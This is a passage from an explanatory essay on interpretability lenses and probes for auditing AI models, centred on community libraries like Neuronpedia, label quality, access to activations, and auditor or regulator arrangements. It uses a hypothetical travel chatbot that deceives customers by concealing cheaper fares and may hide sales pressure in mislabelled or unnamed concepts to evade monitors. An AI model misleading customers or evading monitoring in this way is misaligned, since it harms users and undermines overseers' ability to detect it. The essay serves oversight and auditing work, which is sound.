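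Keeping a lens secret also adds little protection if it shares the published lenses' blind spot. In the example with the 5 per cent blind spot, nearly every answer that gets past all ten published lenses lies in that blind spot. A secret eleventh lens made from the same examples would miss those answers too, while an independent lens would catch 80 per cent of them. To add much protection, a secret lens therefore needs different examples, and preferably a different definition of deception.

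A secret lens can also lose its value if the travel company keeps making new versions of its chatbot until one passes the test.

A mixed arrangement could get some of the benefits of both. The company would publish its default lenses, with their training examples and error rates. An outside auditor would build a few others from different examples and use them only on finished chatbots. Before testing, the auditor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each withheld lens, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the lens but lets others confirm later that the file hasn't changed. After a few uses, the auditor would build new lenses and publish the old ones for others to check. HatCat's licence allows this, because anyone may use the code to train lenses and keep them private.

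If the chatbot runs on a closed model, though, the auditor can do none of this unless the developer gives access to the activations.

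## What it takes to run a community library

The travel company could avoid this obstacle by running its chatbot on an open model, whose weights anyone can download. An auditor could then read the model's activations directly, and might find that others had already trained lenses for it.

Neuronpedia, the obvious place to look, covers about 40 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Visitors can search 50 million features and vectors, run their own text through a model to see which ones activate, and use them to steer the model. Most of the material comes from outside contributors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Fudan University, Goodfire and individual researchers. An auditor would find many features there but would probably have to build a lens for concealed fares.

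### What "open" means

A library is openly licensed if others may copy and change it, and openly hosted if anyone can use or download it. It is community-maintained if people outside the founding organisation also decide what goes in and repair what breaks. The travel company could keep using an openly licensed library after its builders lost interest, but it would get lenses for next year's model only if someone were still maintaining the library.

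Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, describes the site's code and data as MIT-licensed, which allows almost any reuse. Lin (2025) says in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that anyone can run a private copy with their own models and lenses, and import more than four terabytes of the site's data. By April 2026, GitHub had 98 copies of the code for people to modify, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

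Neuronpedia is only partly community-maintained. Many people supply lenses, labels and code, but its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names the founder, Johnny Lin, as the primary contributor.

Lenses released by laboratories are usually hosted openly but not maintained by a community. Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed the J++ lens through Anthropic's fellowship programme and published ready-made lenses for open models. Their post is part of a series whose results Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. If the travel company adopted this lens and then changed models, it might have to fit a new lens itself.

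Smaller projects depend even more on their founders. The package traitinterp builds trait vectors for open models and includes six extracted traits. Its code is public, but users send bug reports to a single developer. HatCat is also openly licensed and invites outsiders to take part, but the invitation alone doesn't make it community-maintained.

### How features get their labels

Neuronpedia once relied on volunteers for labels. It began in 2023 and soon became a game, with leaderboards and an item shop, in which players explained what a model's neurons responded to. They submitted over 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half scored higher than GPT-4's. The site dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

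Language models can write far more labels than people can. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

These labels can be wrong enough to mislead someone searching for a concept. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that the site's older method labelled as a mix of locations, political words and code. A new method also showed the labelling model which words the feature made more likely, and the label became "cities". Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the token after the feature's strongest response was always an 8.

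Neuronpedia made the new labels the default for ten layers of one model in its circuit-tracing tool. Lin concedes that the new method may be worse at finding subtle patterns in longer texts, though he had not yet found a case of this. A chatbot that steers a customer away from a cheap fare over several turns would produce this kind of pattern.

Users can correct a label by adding a better one or by voting, but there are too many features for people to check them all. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "directives related to code contribution and modifications". GPT-4o-mini wrote the label at a bot's request. The feature's page lists no comments and no known activations, so a visitor has no text to compare with the label. Another Neuronpedia entry contains what appear to be the labelling model's working notes, including its instructions to be concise.

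Automatic scoring can find some bad labels. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes a test in which a language model is given a label and a text with certain words highlighted, and predicts whether those words should activate the feature. The highlighted words did activate the feature in some texts and were chosen at random in others. If the label is "cities", the model should accept a highlighted "Lisbon" and reject a highlighted "because".

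This checks whether the label predicts when the feature is active, but not whether the feature affects what the model does. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2025) therefore added a score based on intervening on the feature. This score could explain some features that existing methods missed.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Neuronpedia developers Lin and Chanin (2026) call many of the choices in automatic labelling "vibes-based", such as the wording of the prompt and the data shown to the model. They tested labels by using a natural language autoencoder to turn each one back into an activation, then comparing that activation with the feature's direction, but the scores were almost always very bad. Comparing the label with the autoencoder's description of the feature worked better.

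### Access to activations

Visitors to Neuronpedia can't run any Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT model there. Lin mentions graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5, but these came from Anthropic's paper, so visitors can study how the model processed Anthropic's examples but can't test new sentences.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights and activations, which lets them run stronger attacks, study the model's internals directly and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also argues for giving auditors documentation, code and details of the training data. Because developers worry about leaks, the paper proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on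 the developer's premises.

In late 2026, access to the leading closed models still depends on private arrangements, such as OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire and three other evaluators. That agreement is a step towards outside checking, but it doesn't help a volunteer who wants to contribute a lens. It helps a travel company's customers only if the evaluators happen to test for concealed fares.

A developer could let outsiders build simple probes without releasing the model. An auditor would send labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers, and the developer would run the model on them and return the average activation for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a difference-of-means probe. The developer could then apply the probe to each new answer and return only a score. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to run the right model and report the numbers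 honestly. Sending some examples twice would expose careless mistakes, but it wouldn't catch a developer who falsified the numbers consistently.

Open models have practical limits too. Neuronpedia limits each user to 120 autoencoder explanations an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, for a maximum of 1,920 tokens. An auditor could examine a few suspicious replies this way, but the travel company would have to run the tools on its own hardware to monitor every conversation.

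### Testing, updating and retiring lenses

A library needs shared tests so that contributors can't choose whichever test suits their lens. *AXBENCH* provides one for detecting and steering concepts, and Neuronpedia hosts lenses from that project. For lenses that read out the information a model is keeping active, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends WorkspaceBench. Neuronpedia also lists SynthSAEBench, which contains 16,000 artificial features. Because researchers made these features, they know the right answers, which they rarely do with a real model.

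These tests are good for ruling out poor methods, but the travel company can't use them to find out whether a particular lens detects concealed fares. A contributor can also keep adjusting a lens until it scores well on a public test. Lin and Chanin asked for benchmarks that "aren't easily gameable" when they sought help with testing natural language autoencoders.

Replications are another kind of test. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, reports a failed attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantages on GPT-2. The lens did worse than the older logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this is the same as using a Jacobian lens whose table J leaves every activation unchanged.

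The replicators first fitted their lens on 30 sequences, while the original used about 1,000. Refitting on 150 changed little. This doesn't refute the original work, because GPT-2 is very small and old, and 150 sequences is still far from 1,000. But a library should let people record such a result beside the lens, because someone planning to use the lens on another small model would want to know.

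Two lenses with the same name can also differ in quality. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers Jacobian lenses fitted on 25 prompts, while *jspace-lenses* offers some fitted on 1,000. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples, so, other things being equal, the 25-prompt lenses have

√(1,000 / 25) ≈ 6.3

times as much of it. The collections also differ in how they define the lens, as one maps activations to the model's next-to-last layer and the other to its last. Both document these choices, but a panel that displayed only the words "Jacobian lens" would hide them.

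Updating a lens can change the travel company's readings even if the chatbot stays the same and the new version is better. *R-lens* introduced a "drop-in replacement" for the Jacobian lens, and the J++ lens is another. Such replacements are easy to adopt, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* was already describing the J++ lens a month after its release. The company should therefore record the lens version with each stored reading, and run both versions on the same conversations before switching.

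The software that reads the activations can also introduce errors. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a program with 34 standard reading points that work across different kinds of model. Its developers compared its outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several errors in the other programs. Even a good lens would have given wrong readings in a program with one of these errors.

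New models create the most regular work. Neuronpedia had Jacobian lenses for 36 models in July 2026, the week they launched, and was asking for more, especially on larger models. These lenses are fairly easy to refit because they need no labelled examples. Retraining a deception probe is also easy if someone has kept the examples, but maintainers must recheck its threshold and error rates on the new model.

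Maintainers also need a way to retire a lens that turns out to be bad. Deleting it would stop new users from choosing it, but nobody could then recheck the readings it had already produced. It would be better to keep the file, mark it as withdrawn, and give the reason and a replacement. Somebody needs the authority to withdraw a lens promptly, because a company that downloaded it last year won't see a warning in the comments.

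### Trusting a stranger's lens

Anyone who alters the examples that define a concept can change the concept's reading, and inspecting the finished lens won't reveal the change. A Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations each contain 3,584 numbers, has 3,584 × 3,584 numbers per layer, or nearly 13 million.

Users therefore need to know where a lens came from. Neuronpedia already records some of this information for labels, including the labelling method, the model that wrote the label and the account that requested it. A probe needs a fuller record, including its training examples and the exact version of the model. The traitinterp package stores a fingerprint of the examples used to make each vector and warns users if the examples have changed since.

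Reproducible training lets someone else check the record. If the travel company downloads a probe along with its examples and code, it can retrain the probe and compare the new direction with the downloaded one. For a difference-of-means probe, the two should be almost identical. If they aren't, either the record is incomplete or somebody has changed the file. But retraining on slanted examples produces the same slanted probe, so somebody also has to read the examples and test the probe on cases that the contributor didn't supply.

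Projects review contributions to very different degrees. *Jacobian Lens Playground* provides a script that anyone can use to fit and publish a lens. Anyone running a copy of the demonstration can then add every compatible lens in a chosen collection by changing one setting. A lens counts as compatible if it works with the software, even if nobody has checked it. According to *Upload Your SAEs*, contributors to Neuronpedia fill in a form, Neuronpedia promises a reply within 72 hours, and a person does part of the uploading. This is slower, but it gives someone a chance to ask questions.

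Reviewers' time is limited, though. In June 2025, Lin apologised for a backlog of code contributions awaiting review. AI assistants can make such backlogs worse by letting people submit work they haven't examined. Lin and Chanin ask contributors not to paste a task into Claude or Codex and paste the results back.

The travel company remains responsible to its customers even if the library is careful. Neuronpedia's terms don't guarantee that anything on the site will work "perfectly or even correctly". This is reasonable for a free research site, but customers who miss a cheaper fare will rightly blame the travel company.

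### Who pays, and whose lenses become the default

Maintaining a library takes money even when volunteers supply the lenses. Neuronpedia began its work on sparse autoencoders with a one-year grant from the Long Term Future Fund, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*. Its supporters now include Open Philanthropy, Manifund and Anthropic. According to its 2025 terms, it had no advertising and no plans to make money.

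Anthropic therefore helps fund the library, contributes to it, and develops closed models that the library's users can't examine. Nothing suggests that this has distorted what Neuronpedia publishes, and without the laboratories' contributions the site would offer much less. But if people used the library to hold Anthropic to account, they would want most of the money to come from elsewhere.

A popular community library can also become the default it was meant to be an alternative to. In the comments on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, one person planned to train a suite of Jacobian lenses and hoped to see them on Neuronpedia or a similar site. Someone replied, "Neuronpedia already did this!" That saves duplicated work, but it also gives the commenter less reason to build their own lenses. Of the nine releases Neuronpedia features most prominently, five come from Anthropic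 or its fellows and two from Google DeepMind.

The open licence limits the damage, because dissatisfied users can copy and change the library, which they can't do with a company's private panel. Few will do so while the original works well, since a copy needs its own hardware and maintainers. A provider who wanted to game a reading would also start with the most widely used lenses. So a successful community library needs a few outsiders who keep building lenses from scratch.

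### Auditors, regulators and lenses fixed in advance

An independent auditor with its own concept set could be one of those outsiders. The best argument for using one is that it has less reason to want low readings and can look for things the provider never listed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives some idea of how much a different list can matter. It used a Jacobian lens to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker, and compared a readout based on Anthropic's word list with one based on a longer list. Across four benchmarks, the median AUROC was 0.531 with Anthropic's list and 0.717 with the longer one.

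On one benchmark, the longer list raised the score from 0.676 to 0.821, and on another neither list did much better than chance. The longer list's readout was also calculated as a difference, so the extra words may not explain the whole gain. Still, both readouts came from the same kind of lens at the same point in the text, and someone who tried only the shorter list would have concluded that the lens was nearly useless for this purpose.

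The main weakness of relying on an auditor is that the developer controls access to a closed model and often pays for the audit, so an auditor who reports too many problems might not be invited back.

A regulator could instead require every company to monitor a minimum set of concepts. Companies could no longer drop an embarrassing lens from that set, and customers could compare companies' results. In the earlier coverage example, requiring lenses for misleading prices and sales pressure would bring every travel chatbot to at least 70 per cent coverage. The minimum set would also give small companies a clear standard to meet.

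But if the regulator only lists names, a company that must have a "deception" lens could still pick the one that flags 2 per cent of answers. The regulator would do better to specify labelled test conversations and a maximum miss rate, and keep some of the conversations secret. Even then, the main weakness is that official lists change slowly. A chatbot might learn a new way to mislead customers long before the regulator added a lens for it, and many companies would do only the minimum.

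Another option is to commit to the lenses before a model's release. The travel company couldn't train its final probe until the chatbot was finished, but before then it could publish the concepts, examples, training method and rule for setting the threshold. That would prevent it from picking the most flattering of its five lenses afterwards. But nobody can list in advance every problem customers will discover.

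Developers can go further and build the concepts into the model. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model trained with more than 33,000 named concepts. The company made its own concept library from millions of documents because it found no suitable one at that scale. The model's score for each possible next token is a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

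A user can therefore see exactly how much each named concept contributed to the score, which an ordinary probe can't show. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is encouraging, though Steerling-8B is small by current standards.

An exact sum doesn't guarantee that the names are right. The first problem discussed in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) is "concept leakage", in which a model stores extra information in a concept's value. Most of the survey's examples come from image models, but the same thing could happen in a travel chatbot. If the chatbot stored sales pressure in the value for "helpful advice", the panel would show a large and exact contribution from helpful advice.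 Sales pressure could also pass through the unnamed concepts or the remainder, where no label would reveal it.
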